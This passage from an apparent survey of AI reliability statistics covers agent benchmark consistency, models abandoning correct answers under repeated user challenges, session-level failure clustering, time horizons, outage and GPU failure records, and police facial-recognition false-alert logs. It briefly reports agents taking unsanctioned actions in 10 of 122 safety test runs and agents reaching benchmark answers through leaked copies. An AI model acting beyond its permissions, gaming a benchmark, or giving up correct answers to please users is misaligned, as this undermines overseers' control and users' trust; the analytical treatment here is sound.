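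To estimate all-of-$k$ success, testers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The estimate is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for $k = 2$ is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64%, but this method slightly overestimates on average. Testers can't directly estimate all-of-eight success from five runs per task, however many tasks they include.

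### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents that issue refunds and change airline bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

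They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but outcomes still varied between runs. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects how it rounds them, and server load can change that order. An identical request to an unchanged model can therefore succeed once and fail the next time.

The twelve metrics fall into four groups.

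- Four consistency metrics compare repeated runs by outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost.
- Three robustness metrics compare accuracy before and after testers make tools fail, change data formats or paraphrase the instructions.
- Three predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Two safety metrics cover how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

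The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, since an average could hide rare but severe violations.

The outcome-consistency score for one task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so an agent that never completes the task gets a perfect score. With only five independent runs, an agent that has a 50% chance of success on each run scores 0.2 on average.

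Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, explains that the first version of this formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. The consistency figures in the preprint are therefore out of date. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a data file and copies on the web, and blocked these routes before producing the final results.

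Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more ways to fail.

The tracker's figures complicate this conclusion. Across the 15 agents, more accurate agents tend to have higher overall reliability scores (correlation of about 0.92). Each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy is associated with an increase of only about 0.026 in the reliability score, but the two scales aren't comparable. The table shows the agents with the highest, median and lowest accuracy, plus one close to the median. The last column is calculated from accuracy and outcome consistency, assuming that the tracker averages both over the two benchmarks in the same way.

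| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall score | Two runs of a task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 44% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 10% |

Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in overall score between the top and bottom rows. The project measures it as 1 minus the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. An agent that claims certainty on every task gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so this part of the reliability score tends to rise automatically with accuracy.

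The last column, the chance that a second run of a task succeeds after a first success, is closer to reliability in the engineering sense. It rises from about 63% for the least accurate agent to 94% for the most accurate. In the middle rows, two agents with nearly equal accuracy repeat their successes 84% and 72% of the time, but the less repeatable one has the higher overall score because it is more robust and more predictable. Anyone choosing an agent therefore needs the separate metrics as well as accuracy and the overall score.

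The separate metrics also moved in different directions. Most agents coped well when testers made tools fail at random with probability 0.2, but some lost accuracy when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which tasks they would get wrong, which users need to know to decide which answers to check. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task.

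Rabanser and colleagues don't present their score as the classical probability of failure-free operation because, they argue, nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent, which demands it will meet or under what conditions it will operate. The objection is strong for a general assistant with access to the whole web. But an airline that uses an agent only for refunds could define all three and then use repeated runs to estimate a failure probability.

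### How many turns before a wrong answer

Unlike repeated runs, which each start fresh, the turns of a conversation build on what came before. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses survival analysis, the statistics of time to first failure, to study how long a model keeps giving a correct answer when a user repeatedly challenges it.

The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, 700 questions from 39 subjects. They kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer, then sent up to eight scripted challenges in each. For example, they asked whether the model was sure, claimed expertise, insulted the model or cheerfully agreed with a wrong answer. The failure event is the first incorrect answer, and time is measured in rounds of challenge. If the model is still correct after round eight, the conversation is censored,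 like a device still running when a test ends. The data contain 36,951 turns.

Because the clock moves in whole rounds, the *hazard* $h(t)$ is the probability that the model fails in round $t$ given that it has answered correctly until then. The chance of surviving through round $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \left(1 - h(u)\right).$$

If the hazard is 10% in every round, the model survives eight rounds with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, the same as the probability of eight successes in a row at a 90% success rate. In one test set, the model survived all eight rounds in 52 of 140 conversations, or 37%. A constant hazard of about 12% a round would produce that share.

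Li and colleagues compared several ways to relate the hazard to the content of a conversation. The *Cox model* multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the measured conditions:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x(t)}.$$

In an *accelerated failure time* model, the predictors instead stretch or shrink the time to failure. The study also fitted a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees.

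The three approaches ranked conversations by risk about equally well. Given two conversations, the best accelerated model identified the one that would fail earlier 87% of the time, compared with 86% for the basic Cox model and 85% for the forest. The accelerated models' predicted probabilities appeared much more accurate, with an average Brier score of about 0.18 against 0.34 for the Cox model (lower is better). That advantage needs checking because one accelerated model has a published error of 0.000 at round eight, which would require almost perfect prediction of which conversations survived. The evaluation may have treated censored conversations as if they had failed at that round.

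The study's main finding is that larger shifts in meaning between consecutive prompts went with a much higher risk of failure. Li and colleagues measured these shifts by turning each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the distance between one prompt and the next. For GPT-4o, the estimated hazard ratio was about 4.7, and in the accelerated model, the estimated time to failure was about 15% of what it would otherwise be.

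Every follow-up in these conversations is one of eight scripted challenges to the same answer, so the subject never changes. A large jump means that the next challenge was unusually different from the previous one, perhaps because it named a specific wrong answer. The study therefore shows that some sequences of challenges are more dangerous than others. It doesn't test the effect of changing the subject, as when a customer moves from a billing question to a travel question.

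The second finding, that a large total distance over the whole conversation protects the model, is less convincing. The total can only grow, so conversations that survive longer have more time to accumulate distance. The accelerated model uses summaries of whole conversations, so if those summaries stop at the first failure, part of the apparent protection is a result of surviving longer. Li and colleagues argue that agreement between the Cox and accelerated models rules out a statistical artefact, but both models could have this problem. They also describe the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated distance as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, which contradicts this finding.

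The models may still be useful for monitoring. Li and colleagues calculated the risk of failure within the next two rounds and raised an alert when it passed a threshold. These alerts came before 76% of the failures, with a median lead of two rounds, and were false in 19% of the conversations that survived. A simple threshold on distance caught 62% of the failures, with false alerts in 32% of the surviving conversations. These results come from replayed conversations, and nobody has shown that acting on the alerts prevents failures. The study is also a kind of accelerated test because challenges arrive in every round, so its hazard per round is not the failure rate in ordinary conversations.

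### A hidden state that carries over

People often give a model several different tasks in one session. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends a hierarchy of domains and subdomains like HIP-LLM's to sessions in which the model keeps earlier tasks in its context. The paper's *hidden Markov model* assumes that a session is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, and that the current state affects the chance of success.

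For example, a session might switch between a good condition, in which the model succeeds on 95% of tasks, and a bad one, in which it succeeds on 50%, perhaps because of an early mistake. After each task, a good session turns bad with probability 0.05 and a bad session recovers with probability 0.2. In the long run, the session is good 80% of the time, so the average success rate is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 86%.

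If the ten tasks in a session were independent, all ten would succeed with probability $0.86^{10}$, or 22%. The hidden state raises this to about 36%, because a session that starts well tends to stay good. Failures cluster in fewer sessions. After a failure, the next task fails with probability 31%, compared with 11% after a success. A user is therefore more likely to have either a flawless session or a terrible one than if the tasks were independent.

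In the full model, each subdomain $j$ has its own success probability in each hidden state $s$:

$$\Pr(\text{success on task } t \mid j_t = j,\ Z_t = s) = \theta_{j,s}.$$

Here $Z_t$ is the hidden state when the model attempts task $t$. A matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states. The analyst sees only each task's type and whether the model succeeded, and estimates the states and probabilities from that sequence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues choose the number of states by testing which number best predicts held-out outcomes. In experiments with Anthropic and OpenAI models on four datasets, they found that ignoring dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident.

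They chose hidden states over two simpler alternatives. A regression on previous outcomes can represent the effect of the last failure but not a lasting condition behind several failures. A change-point model can detect a sudden drop in performance but is less suited to gradual change. Hidden states are more flexible, though they have no fixed meaning. A "bad state" could be a confused context or a run of hard questions, because the task labels record the type of question but not its difficulty.

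Experimenters could separate these explanations by giving the same sequence of tasks to two copies of a model, one in a continuous session and one with a fresh session for every task. If failures cluster only in the continuous session, the session history is causing the clustering, whereas if they cluster in both, the cause is the tasks themselves.

The model also has a separate hidden state for each domain, so it can't represent a coding mistake affecting a later reasoning task in the same session. It uses a constant chance of moving between states, although a session with a very full context may deteriorate faster. These assumptions simplify the estimation but leave out plausible effects of a long conversation.

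### What 2,000 related answers are worth

Suppose an operator collects 2,000 answers from 200 conversations of ten answers each. If outcomes in the same conversation are correlated, the tenth answer adds less information than the first. Let $m$ be the number of answers per conversation and $\rho$ the correlation between any two outcomes in it. The variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by the factor

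$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The *effective sample size* is therefore $2{,}000/3.7$, or about 540, meaning that the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 540 independent ones. With no correlation it would be 2,000, and with perfect correlation it would be 200, one for each conversation.

If 2% of the answers are failures, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, while the correct figure is 0.60. If no answer fails, the same assumption gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.15%, while using the effective sample size gives about 0.55%. The second bound is only a rough guide, because the operator can't estimate the correlation from a record without failures and has to take it from elsewhere.

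If the correlation stays at 0.3 between all pairs of answers in the same conversation, the effective number of answers from 200 conversations can't exceed $200/0.3$, or about 670, however long the conversations are. Checking one random answer in each of 2,000 separate conversations takes the same amount of labelling as checking all ten answers in 200, and gives nearly four times as much information.

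A hidden state that comes and goes reduces the effective sample size less, because answers far apart in the session are almost independent. In the two-state example, the average correlation between answers in a session of ten is 0.11, so 2,000 answers provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

The same calculation applies to repeated benchmark runs. Each model had 130 runs across the 26 τ-bench tasks. For the most accurate agent in the tracker, the combined results of both benchmarks imply a correlation of about 0.7 between runs of the same task. If that also holds for τ-bench alone, the 130 runs provide about as much information as 34 independent tasks, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Small differences between models could easily be due to chance. More runs would measure performance on these 26 tasks more precisely, but testing how well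 the result applies to other tasks would require adding tasks.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions also make results look too certain. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that all of them fail.

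### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Agents do longer tasks than chatbots, so predicting success from a task's length would be useful. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures length by the time skilled people need to complete the task. It runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their results. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

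In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these results. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The reasoning is natural for a task with many steps, if each step can fail and one failure ruins the whole task. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is then

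$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. This is the Poisson process with constant intensity, with human minutes as the exposure. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% success follows directly:

$$T_{80} = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}.$$

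Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, is a good test of the constant-hazard rule because METR reported both the 50% and 80% horizons on its older set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. The table compares the constant-hazard prediction with a curve of this form that passes through METR's two published values.

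| Length of task for a person | Success under constant hazard | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |

The agent did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's rule predicts. The form of the curve explains only a little of this difference. A logistic curve with the same midpoint as the constant-hazard curve, and the same slope at that point, has an 80% horizon of about 106 minutes, still nearly four times METR's figure. Sampling error could matter more, particularly for the longest tasks, because METR had few of them. METR has since revised its set of tasks, so these figures aren't its current estimates. A fair test of newer models would need both horizons from the new set.

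Differences between tasks could produce the whole gap even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent always succeeds on the easy half of the tasks at every length, and fails at a constant rate on the hard half, with a 50% horizon of 37 minutes. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds on about 60% of the hard half, which makes 80% overall. On 289-minute tasks, it fails nearly all of the hard half, so its overall success rate is 50%. This mixture reproduces both of METR's figures, but it is only an illustration, since no real agent always succeeds on half of all day-long tasks.

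As with all-of-k success, averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty gives more long runs of success than the average failure rate suggests. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The tracker's figures support this explanation indirectly, because outcomes on the same task agree far more often than they would if every task were equally hard.

The hazard may also actually fall during a task. An agent may be most likely to fail while working out what the task requires, and less likely once it has a sound plan. It may also notice and correct its own mistakes, so that one bad step doesn't ruin the result. Testers can't distinguish these explanations from differences between tasks by looking at overall success rates. They could instead join short tasks of known difficulty into longer ones. If the agent succeeds on each of two tasks 80% of the time,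 a constant hazard would give a 64% success rate on the pair. Testers could also run the same task repeatedly and record when each run first goes wrong.

The choice of curve matters most for operators who need high reliability. For 99% success, a constant hazard gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about four minutes, while the logistic curve through METR's two figures gives seven seconds. Both estimates extend a curve far beyond the success rates used to describe it, so neither is a credible measurement. An operator who needs 99% success has to test the model directly on many short tasks.

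### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

Clustering also affects counts of what agents do wrong during a run. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs.

If every run had the same Poisson rate, the average would be $19/122$, or 0.156 actions per run. The expected number of runs with at least one action would be

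$$122\left(1 - e^{-0.156}\right) \approx 18.$$

If 19 separate actions were distributed at random among 122 runs, the chance that they would all occur in 10 or fewer runs would be below 1 in 10,000. A single rate for all runs therefore describes the counts poorly.

The gamma frailty model from the self-driving study, which gives each unit its own random rate, can match both the average and the number of affected runs. The variance of the counts is then about three times their mean, so the 19 actions carry about as much information about the average as six independent ones would.

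The Institute's runs mixed different models, so a few models prone to unauthorized actions could account for much of the clustering. One unauthorized action may also make the next easier, for example by giving the agent access to another system. The totals are consistent with either explanation. Separate counts for each model, with the time of every action, would show whether the clustering remains among runs of the same model and whether a first action makes a second more likely. Safeguards were switched off in these runs, so neither 10 in 122 nor 19 in 122 estimates how often the same models would act this way in normal service.

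## Field records that count both failures and use

To calculate a failure rate in normal service, we need counts of failures and use from the same period. Few operators of AI systems publish both. London's police do for live facial recognition, which compares faces on a street camera with a *watchlist* of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches.

### False alerts on the street

For each deployment of live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, duration, watchlist size, alerts, false alerts and estimated number of faces seen. The rows from 6 January to 16 October add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts.

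If each face is a demand and each false alert a failure, the failure rate is 17 in 4.65 million, or 3.7 per million. Under a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of false alerts is 9.9 to 27.2, or 2.1 to 5.9 per million faces. The chance of 17 or more false alerts is 2.5% at the lower limit, and the chance of 17 or fewer is 2.5% at the upper limit.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that 10 people out of more than three million triggered false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The false-alert rate was about 3.3 per million, so the two records show no sign of reliability growth or decline. With so few events, a moderate change in either direction could easily go undetected.

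Two smaller records show why the choice of denominator matters. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that a British Transport Police trial at railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces, received 61 alerts and called the system "100 percent" accurate.

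| Record | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces (95% range) | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | Not stated | 10 | 3.3 (1.6 to 6.1) | Unknown |
| London, 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 3.7 (2.1 to 5.9) | 0.6% |
| London railway stations | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 (0.05 to 11) | 100% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 (upper bound 17) | 0% |

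The railway trial's false alert rate per face is compatible with that of the street deployments, even though its only alert was false. The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past, and the software found none at the stations. An officer needs that share to decide whether to trust an alert, but the rate per face is more relevant to a passer-by who wants to know the risk of being stopped.

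The absence of false alerts among 180,000 faces in Sussex is only weak evidence that its false-alert rate is lower than London's. At London's 2026 rate, that many faces would produce 0.66 false alerts on average, and there would be none about half the time.

### Who decides, and how many faces

Officers judge whether these alerts are correct, but they can't always tell. The London log separates confirmed from unconfirmed alerts. It lists 49 unconfirmed alerts as "true" and none as false, so every unconfirmed alert counts in the system's favour. In another four deployments, 13 alerts have no classification, although at least seven of them seem to have led to arrests. Even on the extreme assumption that all 62 were false, the false-alert rate would be 17 per million, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests for most operations.

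The face counts are also uncertain. The log labels them as estimates, and 16 of the 21 figures for January are exact multiples of 15, which suggests that someone counted a sample and scaled it up. A person who walks past twice presumably counts as two faces. Published totals for 2025 also differ. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts among "more than three million faces", while Biometric Update quotes a police figure of 4.2 million for "last year". Twelve false alerts would be a rate of 4.0 per million faces with a total of three million, or 2.9 with 4.2 million.

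The 17 false alerts occurred in 16 deployments, almost exactly the number expected if they were spread at random. However, the 80 deployments with at least 20,000 faces had half of all faces but only four of the false alerts. This could be chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. But true alerts were also rarer per face in the busiest places, so the software may capture fewer usable faces in a dense crowd than the estimates assume.

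An operator with better exposure data could also compare false-alert rates between groups of people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten false alerts in the 2024–25 report involved black people. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on who walked past the cameras, which the published log doesn't show. If 40% of the faces had belonged to black people, the probability of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving them by chance would have been about 1%. The probability reaches 5% only when the share is close to half.

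### The matches nobody sees

The log does not record when the software fails to recognise a wanted person who walks past. These missed matches are also failures, and false alerts could fall because misses have risen, as would happen if a camera broke.

Testers can count misses only if they know who is in the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from 2022, when 401 volunteers walked past police cameras among the public, usually ten times each. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on the video twice, with a different watchlist each time. One watchlist included the volunteers' photographs, to measure recognition, and the other left them out, to measure false alerts. Both contained about 180,000 custody images of other people.

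| Match threshold | Volunteers recognised | Expected false alerts with 18,000 people on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column assumes that false alerts are proportional to the size of the watchlist. The threshold and the watchlist are therefore both part of the configuration. London kept its threshold at 0.64 throughout the 2026 log, which makes its totals easier to interpret, but that threshold is on a different scale, so we can't look it up in the table. The 2022 footage was originally collected to test another company's algorithm, NEC's NeoFace.

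If London's software also recognised 89% of the wanted people who passed, its roughly 2,860 true alerts would imply about 350 misses. The recognition rate in the laboratory's test varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, which would imply between 200 and 540 misses. The real number could be higher, because the test's volunteers were told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, and some wanted people hide their faces.

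The test also showed that false alerts clustered in a few people, which can't be seen from the street log. At threshold 55, all seven false alerts came from just three volunteers. The group averages imply that one woman set off a false alert on about half of her ten walks, presumably because she resembles somebody on the watchlist. The average false-alert rate is almost no use for predicting hers. A commuter like her could set off repeated false alerts in a system that almost never produces them for anyone else.

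Other police forces could add to the evidence by publishing comparable logs. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has nearly the same columns and includes deployments with no alerts, so its exposure data also cover days when nothing happened. A police trial in Western Australia scanned more than 900,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, but the published summary doesn't include the number of false alerts.

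### Outages of language services

Public records of language model services mostly cover outages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, collected incident reports for eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They measured the time between failures and the time to recovery. ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than Claude's but happened less often. Failures at both companies followed weekly and monthly patterns, which is inconsistent with a constant failure intensity. OpenAI was better at keeping a failure in one service from affecting its other services.

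Failure frequency and outage duration need separate figures because *availability*, which combines them, can be the same for services with different failure patterns. A service that fails every ten days for four hours is available 98.3% of the time, and so is one that fails every five days for two hours. The longer outages are worse for someone who needs an answer this afternoon, while the more frequent ones are worse for an agent that can't resume an interrupted task.

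Providers' incident records measure exposure only in calendar time. An hour-long outage at noon stops many more requests than one at night, and the provider decides what to report as an incident. We can therefore use these records to estimate how often a provider reports incidents, but not the probability that a request fails.

### Forecasting outages

Yim used a longer record from inside a company, covering seven years of outages in machine-learning services that reach billions of devices. Staff graded the severity of every incident on a five-point scale, and Yim counted those rated medium or worse. In the last three years, staff assigned about 43% of outages to one or more of eight causes. Experiments accounted for 18.6% of all outages, data problems for 11.3% and migrations for 9.0%. The machine-learning category accounted for only 2.9%, so a service can fail even when its model works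 properly.

Yim used the first year for training and validation and then forecast each month's total from the months before it. The contestants were:

- the previous month's value;
- a moving average;
- an autoregressive model, which fits a weighted sum of recent values;
- TimesFM, a *foundation model* that its developers had trained on large collections of other time series.

The table gives each method's lowest mean absolute error, in thousandths of the seven-year outage total.

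| Method | Six test years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 2.09 | 1.52 |
| Moving average | 2.12 | 1.33 |
| Previous month | 2.59 | 2.05 |
| Autoregressive model | 2.62 | 1.76 |

TimesFM was more accurate over the full six years, by 1.3% on this measure and by 6.4% on root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily. It did best in the early years, when outages rose and fell sharply, but the moving average was more accurate once the series had settled down.

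The margins are small. Yim published shares instead of counts, but the monthly shares for one cause change in steps of about 0.00037, each presumably one outage. That implies a total of about 2,700 outages, or 32 a month. On that basis, TimesFM's average error was 5.6 outages and the moving average's was 5.7. If monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 32, even a forecaster who knew the true mean would miss by 4.5 outages on average, so no method could have beaten the moving average by much.

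Forecasts covering the next twelve months were also useful. The moving average overestimated the year's experiment-related outages by 2%, while the autoregressive model underestimated them by 6% and TimesFM by 9%. These tests are optimistic because Yim seems to have chosen how many past months each method used by comparing errors over a period that included the forecast year.

### A stock of faults that keeps refilling

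Yim excluded software reliability growth models from this comparison beforehand, partly on theoretical grounds. The Goel-Okumoto model assumes a fixed initial number of faults that testing gradually removes. But developers change an online service every day or week, which adds faults and sometimes removes old ones along with a discontinued feature. Operating mistakes also cause outages.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose developers add $r$ new faults per unit of exposure, while each existing fault still has detection rate $b$. If the service starts with $N_0$ faults, the failure intensity is

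$$\lambda(t) = r + (bN_0 - r)\,e^{-bt}.$$

With $r = 0$ this is the Goel-Okumoto curve. In the earlier example of 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per thousand calls, suppose developers add one fault per thousand calls. The intensity starts at 2 failures per thousand calls and falls towards 1, where repairs only just keep up with new faults. After 200,000 calls it is 1.02, about 28 times the 0.037 predicted by the model with a fixed stock of faults. If developers add more than two faults per thousand calls, reliability declines from the start, which the fixed-stock model can't represent.

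Yim's statistical evidence against growth models is less convincing than this argument. He fitted 56 standard distributions to the cumulative outage record and found that the best two, the beta and wrapped Cauchy, each needed two parameters. He concluded that one-parameter growth models are too simple, but the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models have two parameters each. In the monthly data, a uniform distribution, which corresponds to a constant outage rate, also passed the test comfortably. A Goel-Okumoto curve with a very low detection rate is almost a straight line, so it should pass too. A fairer trial would have made monthly forecasts with growth models, refitted them each month and compared their errors with the moving average's.

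### Three faults without an outage

A service can respond to every request and still give worse answers. Anthropic described such a case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Three infrastructure faults overlapped in August and early September.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when the company's routing system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to that model. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the misrouting far more common, and it reached 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on the company's own platform by 16 September.

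On 25 August, a bad configuration on another group of servers made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A code change deployed also on 25 August exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for its chips. The fault meant that Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes excluded the most probable next word from its options. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September.

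None of this would appear in a record of outages, because the servers kept responding. The routing fault was present for more than three weeks before complaints increased at the end of August. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems.

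A small share of misrouted requests is hard to detect from the overall fault rate. Suppose 5% of normal answers and 15% of misrouted ones are faulty. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, raters would have to judge about 1.2 million answers from before it and as many from after. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6%, and about 3,300 answers from each period would be enough. If the record includes which kind of server produced each answer, raters can compare the two kinds using about 140 answers from each. Recording the configuration with every request therefore helps far more here than collecting more ratings.

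Once the routing fault had sent a request to the wrong server, follow-up messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. The share of requests misrouted therefore understates how badly the fault affected the users it reached.

### Graphics processors and training runs

Classical lifetime methods are best suited to the computing hardware that runs these services. Each graphics processor (GPU) has a serial number and an installation date, and any failure or replacement is recorded. GPUs still running are censored observations. Hong and colleagues regard methods for assessing hardware as mature, so they direct AI reliability research towards software.

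In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, an early large example, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Titan had 18,688 GPUs, and their survival depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat from each position.

Interruption is the main concern in large training jobs because one failed part can stop thousands of processors. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 GPUs. That is one every three hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly six years of running a single GPU. If failures are independent and each GPU adds $\lambda$ interruptions per hour, a job on $n$ GPUs runs for $1/(n\lambda)$ hours on average before an interruption. At Meta's rate, a job on 1,000 GPUs would run for about two days, and one on 100,000 GPUs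 would run for about half an hour.

Failure rates vary between clusters and between GPU generations. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one of Meta's research clusters and 2.3 in another. With eight GPUs per server, those rates equal one failure per 30,000 and 82,000 GPU-hours. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, compared A100 and H100 GPUs over two and a half years of operation. The newer H100s had memory errors about three times as often per GPU, but their other critical hardware was more resilient.

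Even these records leave out failures that nobody noticed. Meta's list for the Llama 3 run attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. It attributes only six to *silent data corruption*, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and that count excludes any cases the engineers didn't catch.

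## Incident reports that do not count use

Many public accounts of AI failures end up in collections of incident reports. These describe events that somebody noticed and published, but don't record how much people used the systems. Without that denominator, failure rates can't be calculated as they were from the police logs and GPU records.

### What one entry contains

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known collection of AI incident reports, the AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modeled it on industries such as aviation, which record their failures so that engineers can avoid repeating them. AI companies, by contrast, kept making the same mistakes.

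Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, and human editors review it. An incident is a case in which an AI system played a part in causing, or nearly causing, harm. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a further category, the *variant*, for an event whose causes and harms resemble those of an earlier incident.

Each database entry groups an event with the reports about it. The database had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, or about 4.4 reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Counting reports therefore gives more weight to events that attracted more coverage.

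Hong and colleagues reviewed the 126 incidents available in October 2021 and judged 72 to be related to reliability. Twenty-nine of those involved deaths or injuries. To analyse the stories, they had to turn each one into a row of data listing the company, its sector, the system, the algorithm, the cause and any injuries. The rows don't include the software version or how much the system was used.

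The 29 injury cases are 40% of the 72, but the share of all AI failures that injure someone could be far lower. If the press covered half of the failures that injure someone and one in 10,000 of the rest, the 29 injury cases would represent 58 failures and the other 43 would represent 430,000. The true share with injuries would then be about 0.01%.

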